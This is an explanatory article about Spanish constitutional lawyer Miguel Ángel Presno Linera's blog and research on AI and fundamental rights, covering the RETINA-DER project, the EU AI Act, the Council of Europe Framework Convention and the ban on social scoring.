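# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera's blog "El derecho y sus circunstancias" on artificial intelligence

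## The blog, its author and its readers

"El derecho y sus circunstancias" ("Law and its circumstances") is the Spanish-language blog of Miguel Ángel Presno Linera, professor of constitutional law at the University of Oviedo in Spain. Much of his recent work is about artificial intelligence and constitutional rights. He writes about the European rules on AI and the programs that Spanish authorities use to make, or help make, decisions about individuals, and he looks to binding law to keep such systems within constitutional limits. He also leads RETINA-DER, an Oviedo research project on AI and the Spanish state, which has its own blog.

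The blog shares its title with a separate work, the Spanish legal philosopher Juan Antonio García Amado's book *El derecho y sus circunstancias* (2010), which the Universidad Externado de Colombia published in a series on legal theory. This can mislead people searching for the blog. Both titles recall José Ortega y Gasset's line "I am myself and my circumstance", which most educated Spaniards know, so the coincidence is less surprising.

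There is little firm evidence about the blog itself. Presno Linera (2022) lists it with his email addresses and Twitter account in the author note to an article on AI in the *Revista Jurídica de Asturias*, a regional law journal. The blog therefore existed by 2022, and he was pointing fellow lawyers to it. He does not give its starting date in the note. Neither the note nor the interim report on RETINA-DER covers how often he posts, how much of the blog concerns AI or how many people read it.

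His signed publications show more clearly when he turned to AI. In 2021 he published an account in *Diálogos jurídicos* of the state of alarm, the emergency regime that Spain used during the pandemic, from its origins to COVID-19. The article on AI and a short book, *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, followed in 2022. RETINA-DER's list of publications includes three of his works from 2023, seven from 2024 and three from the first months of 2025. Judging by their titles, all but one concern AI or algorithms. It is plausible that AI took over the blog at the same pace, but the list does not show when the blog posts were written.

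### The constitutional vocabulary

Presno Linera's arguments about AI depend on a general theory of fundamental rights under the Spanish Constitution of 1978, which he published in 2004 with five colleagues (Bastida, Villaverde, Requejo, Aláez and Fernández). In the 2022 article, he credits everything he says there about the theory to their joint study.

A fundamental right is a right that the constitution guarantees and binds every public authority to respect, including the legislature. Parliament can repeal an ordinary statutory right whenever it has the votes, but it cannot do the same to a fundamental right. Under article 53.1 of the Constitution, only a law may regulate the exercise of a fundamental right. That law must respect the right's "essential content", and the Constitutional Court can strike it down if it does not. A person who believes that a public authority has violated some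 of these rights, such as equality before the law, privacy or the right to a fair hearing, can also take a complaint called the *recurso de amparo* to the Constitutional Court after failing in the ordinary courts.

The general theory of fundamental rights is the part of constitutional law concerned with who holds each right, whom it binds, what it protects, how the state may limit it and how courts enforce it. Suppose a town council buys a program that ranks applicants for public housing, and the program pushes applicants from one district down the list. A lawyer trained in this theory would first ask whether all the applicants, including foreigners, hold the right to equal treatment, and then whom that right binds. It certainly binds the council, but the company that wrote the program is a private party, and lawyers have long disputed how far fundamental rights apply between private parties.

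Next the lawyer has to decide what equality protects against, since a ranking can discriminate unintentionally. If the ranking treats people differently, the council needs a legal basis for the difference and a good enough reason. The last question is enforcement, which will be difficult for an applicant if nobody can or will explain how the program works. Courts were answering most of these questions long before anyone bought such a program. This is much of the method's appeal to a constitutional lawyer, who can start from existing case law and find the questions it doesn't answer.

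Article 1.1 of the Constitution describes Spain as a social and democratic state under the rule of law (*Estado social y democrático de Derecho*). The formula combines legal limits on power, democracy and welfare duties, but these parts do not have equal force in court. The Constitution places many welfare duties, including health care and housing, under "guiding principles" of social and economic policy. Under article 53.3, people can invoke those principles before the ordinary courts only as the laws that develop them allow.

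The difference has practical consequences for public algorithms. BOSCO, the Spanish government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, involves both kinds of right. The discount rests on ordinary law, which parliament may change, but the right not to suffer discrimination when the state grants the discount is fundamental. VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for estimating the risk of another attack on a victim of gender violence, affects the rights to life and physical integrity, which article 15 protects directly.

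Two European texts add to this national framework. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. As a regulation, it applies in Spain without a Spanish statute. The Framework Convention is a 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, the wider body to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs. It binds the parties that ratify it. Presno Linera (2025) compares the two texts in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Europa*. He writes in particular about social scoring, which the AI Act bans. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to disadvantages that are unjustified or arise in an unrelated context.

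### RETINA-DER and its blog

Presno Linera used the constitutional formula in the title of his research project, "The challenges of artificial intelligence for the social and democratic state under the rule of law". The Universidad de Oviedo's *Informe científico-técnico intermedio*, the project's interim report to its funder, lists a start date of 1 September 2023, an end date of 31 August 2026 and a grant of 45,000 euros for direct costs. No final report has been found. The latest events in the interim report took place in May 2025, so its figures don't cover about the last fifteen months of the project.

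Presno Linera set up the project's blog with two colleagues, Patricia García Majado and Daniel Jove Villares, and the three run it together, along with accounts on X, Bluesky and YouTube. By the time of the interim report, five members had written for the project's blog, in Spanish and English.

The RETINA-DER front page has a post in English by Presno Linera about *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI. It also has a post by Josefa Ridaura Martínez, another member of the team, on the advantages of facial recognition as a security tool and the difficulties it creates for fundamental rights. A third post has an Italian title.

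Other entries are short notices. RETINA-DER's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records García Majado's talk in Maastricht on 19 June 2025 about whether AI is a "normative power". RETINA-DER's *The prohibition of artificial intelligence systems that evaluate and classify people* (2025), posted on 29 August, announces a new chapter by Presno Linera in a few lines of Spanish under an English title, with a copy of the chapter to download. All these entries are from the project's blog, so they are not a sample of what Presno Linera posts on his own.

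The team also keeps longer records of its events. In May 2025 it helped to organise an international week in Oviedo on the social and legal impact of AI. *1a Semana Internacional* (Inturri, 2025) covers the four days talk by talk and reports what the speakers argued, including Presno Linera on regulation.

The university's Centre for the Study of the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence, which Presno Linera helped to start, paid a third of the cost of that week. It also financed an edition, coordinated by Presno Linera, of the two European texts. The centre grew out of conversations between him, his colleague Roger Campione, who works on the philosophy of law, and the computer scientist Irene Díaz Rodríguez, and it has been active since July 2024. LaboratorIA, a seminar series that the team means to continue after the grant, opened on the first day of the week.

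By the interim count, the team had produced 33 publications and 21 videos and made 59 conference appearances. Presno Linera's name appears on 13 of the publications and in 24 of the conference entries. He wrote four of those publications with his team colleague Anne Meuwese, and one of the 13 is a journal survey in which several constitutional lawyers answered the same questions.

The totals also somewhat overstate the amount of work on AI. The publications are in five languages, but the Dutch and Polish work is by colleagues, and the Polish publication is a chapter on financial technology in Brazil. Another of the 33 publications is about transparency legislation in the Spanish region of Extremadura. The team gives no viewing figures for the videos and no download or citation counts for the publications, so the totals don't show the size of the audience.

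None of them belongs to "El derecho y sus circunstancias". In the interim report, the team describes the project's website, blog and social media accounts one by one but leaves out Presno Linera's personal blog. He may well use it to pass on the same material, but the report provides no evidence either way.

### Audiences in person

Presno Linera's reach is easiest to document through his public appearances. For a science week he gave four talks entitled "Artificial intelligence in my daily life: know your rights", three at secondary schools in Trubia, Luanco and Oviedo and one at an adult education centre in Oviedo. The interim report lists no other team member for these talks. He also staffed a project stand at the university's night for researchers in September 2024.

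Presno Linera has also addressed judges and public officials. In November 2023 he spoke on fundamental rights, algorithms and AI at a meeting in Barcelona organised by the training service of Spain's General Council of the Judiciary. In December 2024 he lectured at an event on the digital rights of public employees at the National Institute of Public Administration. Also in 2024, the judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia published his article on VioGén in its bulletin on AI.

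Presno Linera, García Majado and Jove Villares advised the Asturian government on a draft law on citizen participation, which was to take account of what AI systems could offer and the precautions they require. The people who hear such advice apply or draft rules, so a few dozen of them may have more influence on whether an argument is adopted than a large general readership. It is unclear whether any of them acted on what they heard, and the team lists its advice to the Asturian government without recording what came of it.

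The clearest sign of official interest abroad comes from Colombia. On 10 June 2024 Presno Linera spoke at an online event on the use of AI in the administration of justice, organised by the National Commission of Judicial Discipline, the country's highest disciplinary court for the legal system. The Universidad de Oviedo report includes no attendance figure or record of any follow-up.

He has also given talks in Brazil. In November 2023 he spoke in Maceió at a law congress on the judiciary and digitalisation. In May 2024 he gave a paper at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul, in Porto Alegre, on how the European Union regulates the use of AI tools. The following September he lectured on AI and fundamental rights at a seminar in Chapecó, where García Majado spoke on AI and the democratic system. A São Paulo publisher also released his Portuguese-language chapter on AI in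 policing and the courts.

Presno Linera seems to have a real following, though part of it comes from his own academic circle. Thiago Santos Rocha, a member of the RETINA-DER working group, was among the organisers in Chapecó, and Brazilian scholars on the project had come to Oviedo for joint debates by January 2025. The invitations came through personal and academic ties at least as much as through any readership the blog may have built.

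The reviews of the 2022 book are similarly local. Pérez García (2023), in *Miguel Ángel Presno Linera, Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, praised his ability to draw philosophy out of the driest legal questions. Gulías Piñeiro, in *Derechos Fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, likened the book to a lighthouse. Both reviewers were at the University of Oviedo, and Gulías Piñeiro held a student grant in its Department of Public Law, which also houses RETINA-DER. Their reviews show that colleagues read him sympathetically, but are little evidence of how anyone else does. The university also showcases RETINA-DER, which is the only group listed under law in the Universidad de Oviedo's *Pósteres Investigadores y Grupos participantes Semana de Transferencia 2026* (2026), the programme of a week for presenting research to outsiders.

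Invitations from editors are better evidence of Presno Linera's standing outside Oviedo. In November 2023 he spoke on social scoring at a congress in Valencia. His chapter on the ban on social scoring appeared in 2024 in a large Spanish treatise on the AI Act, edited by Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Valencia, and Pere Simón Castellano. In 2025 Cotino Hueso and the Italian scholar Diana-Urania Galetta included a chapter by him in English on the same subject in their commentary on the AI Act, which is free to download. This is the chapter mentioned in the notice of 29 August, where the RETINA-DER team linked to the offprint and the full book but not to "El derecho y sus circunstancias".

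## Why Presno Linera treats AI as a question of fundamental rights

Presno Linera argues for regulating AI because he thinks it can affect nearly all fundamental rights. He concludes that legislators must pass binding rules, since ethical guidance is not enough. He made this argument in an article and a book in 2022, and returned to it in a 2025 survey of constitutional lawyers. None of these is a blog post, so they are evidence of his views but not of what he has written on "El derecho y sus circunstancias".

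### From ethics to binding law

In *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, Presno Linera (2022) takes his claim about scope from a 2018 Council of Europe study on algorithms and human rights. He then groups the rights that AI affects. Police and courts that rely on predictions affect personal liberty and the right to a fair trial. Systems that use personal data affect privacy. Algorithms that predict protests could, in theory, help the police detain people before they gather. He also lists equality, voting, strikes, and access to education and health care.

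Presno Linera's constitutional argument is stronger than the point that AI affects most rights, which is also true of the telephone. Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution already requires the law to limit the use of computing to protect honour, privacy and the full exercise of rights. Presno Linera sees in it the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against an identified danger before science can measure the risk with certainty. He argues that when an AI application affects who holds a fundamental right, or that right's basic powers, safeguards or limits, parliament must regulate it by organic law, a type of statute that needs an absolute majority in the lower house.

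His best evidence is a Constitutional Court judgment of May 2019. Parliament had amended the electoral law to let parties collect personal data on people's political opinions if they offered "adequate safeguards", without specifying them. The Court struck the provision down, holding that the legislature has a constitutional duty to adapt the protection of personal data and that only the legislature could repair the omission. On this reading, parliament can breach the Constitution by legislating too little, which is a stronger claim than that AI laws would be a good idea.

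Fundamental rights have what lawyers call an objective dimension. Besides giving individuals a claim they can bring, a right obliges every authority to make the protected freedom as effective as the law allows. The German Constitutional Court developed the idea in 1958, and the Spanish Constitutional Court adopted it in 1981. Presno Linera thinks that AI, in its present state, transforms the authorities' obligation but leaves the individual claim much as it was.

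Presno Linera cites Daniel García San José, who would set aside the distinction between binding and non-binding rules in any international regulation of AI. This is reasonable for treaties, which take years to negotiate, but less convincing when a public authority makes a decision about one person, who needs a rule to invoke before a judge. Presno Linera follows the European Parliament in matching the rules to the risk, so he does not want a strict law for every program.

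### Who holds rights, and against whom

Under Spanish law a human being holds fundamental rights from birth to death, and Presno Linera sees no reason for technology to change that, since a person with implants is still a person. His example is the artist Neil Harbisson, who had an electronic eye attached to his head. In 2004 the British government refused to renew Harbisson's passport because of the device. Harbisson argued that it was part of his body, and the government eventually accepted a photograph that included it.

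The question of rights is harder for robots. Presno Linera follows David Gunkel in separating whether robots can have rights from whether they should, which gives four possible positions. Spanish constitutional law does not treat robots as natural persons, but companies and associations aren't natural persons either, and the Constitutional Court accepts that they hold some rights, such as honour and the inviolability of their premises. A legislature could therefore give robots legal personality first and consider rights afterwards.

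In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore an "electronic personality" for the most complex autonomous robots. Three years later it declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they cause almost always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Presno Linera describes this as a move from "can and should" to "can but should not", and does not object to it.

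Fundamental rights bind public authorities and the private contractors that exercise public powers, so an authority can't avoid its duties by outsourcing its software. Other private parties are also subject to the Constitution under article 9.1, but Presno Linera leaves open whether a given right binds them directly or only through legislation. He thinks the answer depends on the relationship, and he gives most attention to employers and companies that deal with consumers. For large platforms, he cites the draft of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which would require "gatekeepers" to let users uninstall pre-installed apps and would limit access to users' personal data.

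This is a weak answer to the power of the platforms, as his colleagues have argued. In *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales* (Aba, Balaguer and colleagues, 2025), seven specialists, including Presno Linera, answered the same six questions for the journal *Teoría y Realidad Constitucional*. Francisco Balaguer, of the University of Granada, argues there that platforms design their algorithms to provoke interaction because it brings in advertising revenue, and that this fragments and radicalises public debate. He wants regulators to act on that design, because remedies for the damage come too late.

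### A refused benefit

Welfare is a good test of the theory because a benefit often rests on ordinary law alone. The second chapter of Presno Linera's 2022 book, *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, ends with a section on access to social benefits. In a review of the book, Gulías Piñeiro describes the danger as an algorithm replacing the official who grants, refuses or withdraws aid, and lists the rights at stake as social protection, non-discrimination, human dignity and access to the courts.

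Suppose Marta, a cleaner, applies to a regional government for income support. The government's program compares her data with other records, estimates a high probability of undeclared income and rejects her application. Marta holds the rights, the program has neither rights nor duties, and the regional government is responsible for the decision. If a company runs the program and exercises public power in doing so, the company must also respect fundamental rights. If it only sold the software, its duties come from the contract or legislation.

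The object of a right, in Presno Linera's term, is the conduct or area of life that it protects. Equality protects Marta from discrimination in how the government hands out the money, and data protection gives her control over information about her. He warns that two or three trivial facts, once added to a much larger data set, can generate new data that the person could not have foreseen. If Marta does not know what the program inferred about her, she cannot correct it, and in his view she then has no real fundamental right over her data.

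Presno Linera defines the content of a right as the set of legal powers that defend its object. These may be permissions to act, prohibitions on public authorities, or claims to a service or to legislation. A prohibition would suit Marta's case. When discussing personal liberty and judicial protection, he suggests prohibiting systems that use known or predicted personal characteristics when the authority relies solely on automated processing. The same reasoning extends easily to welfare.

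Marta can complain to the Ombudsman, who supervises public administration, and to the Spanish Data Protection Agency. In court, she can use a fast special procedure for breaches of fundamental rights, an ordinary one for breaches of welfare law, or both at once, with *amparo* as the last resort.

Presno Linera said in the 2025 survey that the courts have sufficient tools, though judges may need training in how AI works. Marta's problem is more likely to be a lack of evidence. Her lawyer can use the general theory to identify the right, but needs legislation that obliges the government to disclose the program's part in the decision to prove that the right was violated.

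### Two charters and a list of gaps

For this reason, the legal form of digital rights matters a great deal to Presno Linera. In July 2021 the Spanish government completed a Charter of Digital Rights. Its drafters meant it to guide public authorities and encourage debate, and they stated that it was not normative and did not aim to create new fundamental rights. Presno Linera concludes that it has no legal value.

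Portugal had adopted its Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Era two months earlier as a statute, Law 27/2021. Article 9 requires authorities and companies to inform people of algorithmic decisions that significantly affect them, and requires those decisions to be open to appeal and audit. In Portugal, someone in Marta's position could cite that article to a judge.

She might not get far with it alone, because the article leaves appeals and audits to "the terms provided for in the law". Balaguer adds that even a charter with legal force stays at the level of ordinary legislation unless the country reforms its constitution. Spain's 2018 data protection statute contains a title of digital rights, including the right to disconnect from work and the right to be forgotten. But Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, the Valencia lawyer who has edited Presno Linera's work on social scoring, says in the survey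 that those rights never had detailed enough regulation behind them to make a tangible difference. What Presno Linera wants requires rules that are legally binding, but binding force alone is not enough to achieve it.

His own list of what Spain lacked in 2022 is more specific than the charter. He called for binding rules on:

- the transparency of algorithms, with clear access to the personal data they use and an easy way to transfer it;
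- effective mechanisms against discrimination and bias, especially for vulnerable people;
- the use of AI by police and courts, and remote biometric identification;
- liability and accountability;
- intellectual property, and the rights of consumers, above all where vital medical devices are involved;
- the duties of those who develop and deploy AI;
- appeals against decisions by AI systems;
- defence and security;
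- transport, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles;
- a national supervisory authority.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. The AI Act sets duties for developers and deployers, and in August 2023 the Spanish government created an agency to supervise AI. Presno Linera approves of a specialised body, since AI affects many rights besides data protection. Cotino Hueso thinks the agency is less independent than it needs to be, given how many rights its work affects.

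### New rights or a wider reading of old ones

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Campaigners call such protections neurorights. The NeuroRights Initiative at Columbia University proposes five: personal identity, free will, mental privacy, fair access to mental enhancement and protection from algorithmic bias.

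Presno Linera has become more doubtful that neurorights require constitutional change. In the 2022 article he gave Chile as an example of how technology might make such change necessary. When asked in the 2025 survey whether Spain's Constitution needs a new right to deal with AI, he answered no, at least for now, because its catalogue of rights is abstract and open enough. He went through the five neurorights and matched each to rights already in the Constitution.

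| Proposed neuroright | Where Presno Linera finds it in the Constitution |
|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Privacy and data protection (article 18) |
| Personal identity | Physical and moral integrity (15) and ideological freedom (16) |
| Free will | Free development of personality (10.1), through rights such as integrity, expression and political participation |
| Fair access to mental enhancement | Non-discrimination (14), among others |
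| Protection from bias | Non-discrimination (14), among others |

Most of this is persuasive. Fair access to enhancement is the weakest fit, because a ban on discrimination stops the state from excluding someone but does not obviously oblige anybody to pay for an implant. Presno Linera's own example is about restricting enhancement. In it, a candidate for a public post who had artificially increased their memory or concentration would upset the equal conditions the Constitution guarantees. Presno Linera would let the legislature exclude that advantage unless everyone could have it.

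Spanish experience supports reading existing rights broadly. Ana Aba Catoira, of the University of A Coruña, points out that the Constitutional Court derived a separate right to data protection from article 18.4 without any amendment. She expects a detailed reform to become outdated quickly. Cotino Hueso also thinks that existing rights cover neurorights. He dismisses Chile's amendment as mostly noise, although he credits it with prompting a more interesting interpretation by the Chilean court. He is more willing than Presno Linera to keep constitutional change as an option, because a new right can educate the public and push courts and legislators to act.

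José Tudela Aranda, secretary general of the Fundación Manuel Giménez Abad, is the most favourable to constitutional reform. A conversation with him led Presno Linera to write the 2022 book. Tudela considers it too early to amend the Constitution, but would eventually like it to include general principles on AI, a stronger right to transparency, and commitments on equality and digital education. He thinks an agreement between the two largest parties would be enough to pass these changes. Cotino Hueso calls constitutional reform in Spain extraordinarily difficult. Both may be right, since the procedure is simple only if the parties agree.

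Mario Hernández Ramos, of the Complutense University of Madrid, proposes letting individuals sue when an AI system undermines their dignity or autonomy. He considers the current theory of rights otherwise adequate, but he limits that judgement to the technology of early 2025 and warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could change it. Models now routinely work as agents, so his warning deserves more attention than when he wrote it.

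Cotino Hueso disagrees with the traditional theory on more than the wording of the Constitution. He argues that a theory built around one person's claim misses harm to groups and to society, which he compares to environmental damage. An algorithm may also sort people into new groups that match none of the categories anti-discrimination law usually protects, and Marta might belong to such a group without knowing it. Presno Linera has to reply from the objective dimension. He supports assessing the effects on fundamental rights before anyone deploys a high-risk system, because the assessment can catch a pattern that no single applicant would see.

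### Harm and progress

Cotino Hueso also thinks that constitutional lawyers rarely give enough weight to the benefits of AI. In his December 2024 answers, which Aba and colleagues published with the others in *Encuesta* (Cotino Hueso, 2025), he proposes a constitutional duty of technological progress, an idea he takes from the jurist Juan Francisco Sánchez Barrilao. In his view, innovation is a means of improving people's lives and securing their rights, so the state should create the conditions for using AI, particularly in the public sector. He can imagine a future "right to AI" in education, health or justice.

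The argument has force because, if a reliable system would detect an illness earlier, a health service that declines to use it also harms patients, and a lawyer who counts only the harm from using AI will miss this. Cotino Hueso does not favour loose rules, either. He lists courts in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Slovakia and Wales that stopped automated systems because the legislation behind them was inadequate. He argues that without good legislation, Spain cannot legitimately use AI against fraud or in health care.

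Presno Linera does not adopt a duty of progress, but his theory leaves room for one. Cotino Hueso bases this duty on human dignity and on the objective dimension of rights, which is the instruction to make them effective. Presno Linera derives his demand for safeguards from the same instruction. He also accepts that AI can help people exercise their freedom of expression and assembly, and that it should make public services easier to use. The two differ mainly in emphasis, though the difference would affect public spending. A duty of progress is also harder to enforce than a prohibition, because a judge would have to decide which technology the state had wrongly failed to adopt.

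Alejandro Huergo Lora, professor of administrative law at Presno Linera's own university, Oviedo, presents another challenge in "Artificial intelligence: a non-catastrophist legal approach", published in Revista Española de Control Externo's *Especial inteligencia artificial, gestión y control público* (2023). According to the introduction by Pascual Sala Sánchez, the journal's director, Huergo Lora defines and classifies AI, identifies potential advances and risks, and then tries to fit the technology into the law. He treats the draft AI Act as the main legislative advance.

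There is a good case for classifying programs first, because one that applies a fixed income limit raises different legal problems from one that predicts fraud. General alarm about "AI" obscures this difference. A lawyer who separates the two can leave the income program to ordinary administrative law and save the special safeguards for the fraud program.

In the same issue of the Revista Española de Control Externo, the state finance inspector Ignacio González argues more boldly against alarm. He considers errors and bias the least of the dangers, although they get the most attention, and leaves them to auditors and mathematicians. He worries more about a system that accurately does a job that violates rights. He argues that calling an algorithm "bad" shifts the blame from the people who chose to use it.

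Presno Linera could accept most of that, since it leads back to legislators and courts. On bias, he grants that officials are also prejudiced and make mistakes, but replies that a prejudiced official affects the people who come to one desk, where colleagues and the public can see what happens. The same prejudice in a program can reach far more people without those informal checks. He gives no figures for how often officials and programs make mistakes, which the comparison needs. A program could make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces and still repeat each one thousands of times.

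## What Presno Linera says about the European rules on AI

The binding rules that Presno Linera called for in 2022 have come mostly from Europe, in the AI Act and the Framework Convention. He welcomed both texts but has grown more critical of the Act since seeing its final version. He gives his views in signed articles, a book chapter, a survey answer and a talk, not in blog posts.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

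The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* (Presno Linera, 2023) traces the idea back to October 2017, when the EU's heads of government asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. Presno Linera wrote most of the article before the negotiations ended and dedicated it to Ibán García del Blanco, one of the European Parliament's negotiators.

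Much of his account concerns the definition of AI, because the Act doesn't apply to programs outside it. The Commission first defined AI as software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex. In late 2022 the member states' governments narrowed this to machine learning and methods based on logic and knowledge, to separate AI from ordinary software. In June 2023 Parliament proposed a definition that listed no techniques and referred to autonomy and outputs. The final text adds that an AI system infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

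In a 2024 article with Anne Meuwese, professor of public law at Leiden University, Presno Linera points out that the EU's AI Act leaves out programs that only carry out rules people wrote in advance. These may include BOSCO. He and Meuwese want national authorities to deal with such programs, because existing law does not always cover them. Inturri (2025), in *El impacto social y normativo de la inteligencia artificial*, reports that Presno Linera gave VioGén as an example of an algorithm outside the Act.

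The other large change concerned foundation models, which companies train on huge amounts of data and which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's proposal did not mention them. Parliament added them in June 2023, and in December the negotiators renamed them "general-purpose AI models".

Under the final text, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Some models pose "systemic" risks, such as serious accidents or damage to democratic processes. Providers of these models must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and national authorities, and protect the models from theft. Presno Linera and Meuwese call these rules the main novelty of the final stages, but mostly summarise the Act's preamble and do not judge whether the duties are adequate.

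### The risk levels

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 5 bans practices that carry an unacceptable risk. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that any use of such systems endangers the Union's fundamental rights and values. Providers of systems with limited risk, such as chatbots, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes no special duties for most everyday software with minimal risk.

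Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. Cotino Hueso explains that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or because it substantially influences decisions for one of 25 listed purposes, in areas such as employment, policing, migration and public benefits. The program that rejected Marta's application for income support would probably count as high-risk, provided it met the definition of AI.

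The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also design the system so that a person can supervise it, disregard its results or stop it.

### How the Act and the Convention differ

Presno Linera and Meuwese compare the two instruments in detail.

| | AI Act | Framework Convention |
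|---|---|---|
| Legal nature | EU regulation that applies directly in every member state | Treaty that binds those that join it |
| Who has the duties | Mainly those who provide or deploy AI | States |
| Reach | The EU market | Open to countries outside Europe |
| Length | 113 articles and 13 annexes | 36 articles |
| Definition of AI | Close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries | Taken from the OECD |
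| Style | Mostly precise rules | Mostly principles that states can fulfil to different degrees |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 35 million euros or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher | National supervision and a conference of the parties |

The two texts have similar principles, including human oversight, equality, privacy, reliability and transparency, but the Convention leaves more for states to decide. On oversight, the Act obliges providers to build in suitable controls, whereas the Convention obliges each state to adopt "adequate" requirements, which the state itself defines. States can also choose whether to apply the Convention's rules directly to private companies or pursue its aims in the private sector by other means.

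The Convention has no fines, but it may have some effect in court. National judges could find a violation if their legal system lets them apply treaties directly and the relevant article is precise enough. Presno Linera and Meuwese also expect the European Court of Human Rights to use the Convention as a guide to interpretation, although the Convention does not mention the Court.

They are probably too hopeful about what the Convention adds inside the EU. They argue that it could strengthen protection there because it covers all AI systems, including those below the high-risk level. Yet they also quote the Commission's view that the Union should apply the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and existing EU law. If that view prevails, someone in Spain with a complaint about a lower-risk system will gain little from the treaty. Cotino Hueso says the Convention supplies the "lyric" and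 the Act the "prose". He suspects the Convention's value is more symbolic than legal, and sees a sign of this in the fact that the United States and Israel signed it immediately.

### The ban on social scoring

Presno Linera has written in most detail about article 5(1)(c), which bans social scoring. In the English chapter that RETINA-DER posted in August 2025, he starts with China's social credit system, in which authorities keep public "red lists" and "black lists" that bring rewards and penalties. He doubts that European legislators feared a copy of it, since privacy has stronger legal protection in Europe. He is more worried about companies that collect data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it, a practice the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism". One of his footnotes wrongly attributes a text from the website of Credit Sesame, an American business,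 to Sesame Credit, the scoring system of the Chinese company Alibaba.

His main Spanish example is Glovo, a delivery platform. Glovo rated its couriers out of five and deducted 0.3 points each time a courier was unavailable for a booked slot without a good reason. Couriers with high scores had first access to orders. In September 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that couriers' freedom to choose their hours was largely theoretical under this system, and that Glovo's couriers were employees.

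Given this concern, Presno Linera is pleased that the final ban covers private companies, since the Commission had proposed it only for public authorities and those acting for them. He also considers it important that legislators extended the ban to protect groups as well as individuals, and to cover characteristics that a system infers. The second change matters because AI is good at extracting new information from existing data.

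Plenty of scoring remains lawful. *Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), a post on the RETINA-DER site, gives public examinations, competitions for grants and the points-based driving licence as examples. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's guidelines, under which the ban applies only if three conditions hold together:

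1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
3. The score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to decide whom to promote. For two years the system gathers data on employees' loans and unpaid bills, infers how reliable each person is and gives them a score. Nuria, a cashier with good appraisals, loses a promotion because she fell behind on a car loan. The ban on social scoring applies because the chain uses a system that rates her behaviour over time, and she suffers at work because of her private finances. Presno Linera gives almost the same example, writing that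 a credit rating should not affect promotion within a company.

If the chain scored cashiers only on punctuality and till errors, and used the results to decide who needs training, the ban would not apply. The data would come from the job, and the consequence would be mild and related to the behaviour. The system would still be high-risk because it evaluates people at work, so the duties on oversight and accuracy would remain.

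Presno Linera goes slightly too far when he writes that nothing would prevent the use of data in the context where they originated. The ban can apply even there if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, as one of his own examples shows. He objects to an employer treating customers' ratings of a worker's friendliness as sufficient grounds for dismissal. If the chain fired Nuria because shoppers thought she smiled too little, the ban could apply even though all the data came from her job.

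### Whether other countries will follow

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the market. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and often finds it cheaper to sell the same EU-compliant product worldwide. It may then press its own government to adopt similar rules, so that its domestic competitors bear the same costs.

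Presno Linera and Meuwese expect this to happen with AI, though perhaps less than with data protection, where Facebook and Microsoft said in 2018 that they would adopt the EU's rules. They note that Bradford herself is sceptical in this case, because the United States still prefers an open market and China prefers state control. They mistakenly write that China approved a general AI law in August 2023. It had only narrower rules, including new ones on generative AI.

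They also cite Marco Almada and Anca Radu, who point out that the Act follows EU product safety law and gives only limited protection to some rights, so countries that copy it may copy that weakness too.

There is some evidence of European influence in Brazil. At the Oviedo conference in May 2025, the Brazilian constitutional lawyer José Luis Bolzan de Morais described a bill under discussion in his country that follows the model of the AI Act. This shows that legislators have borrowed from Europe, but not that companies pushed them to, as Bradford's theory would require.

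Presno Linera and Meuwese call a voluntary version of the process the "Strasbourg effect", after the seat of the Council of Europe. Non-European states, including Japan, Mexico and the United States, helped negotiate the Convention, and others may be invited to join if all the parties agree. Presno Linera and Meuwese think it could become the first global standard on AI. By the time they finished the article, nine states and the EU had signed the Convention. However, a signature does not make a treaty binding, and countries may find the Convention easy to join because it requires so little.

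### Can a law on products protect rights?

In the survey by Aba and colleagues, Presno Linera counts 96 references to fundamental rights in the Act and 356 uses of the word "market". Word counts prove little, but the Act's first stated aim is to improve the internal market. He finds its treatment of high-risk systems reasonable but its bans "somewhat disappointing". Some bans give way to security policy, and others add little because existing law already forbids discrimination. The ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education, and has exceptions even there. He suspects that legislators did not want to hinder Europe's already slow technical progress too much.

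In his May 2025 talk, Presno Linera also raised doubts about how the Act will work in practice. Inturri reports that he questioned providers' wide freedom to assess the risks of their own products and thought it unlikely that people could supervise complex systems without being influenced by them. The first problem is more serious because a company that rates its own system below high risk avoids most of the Act's duties, including human oversight.

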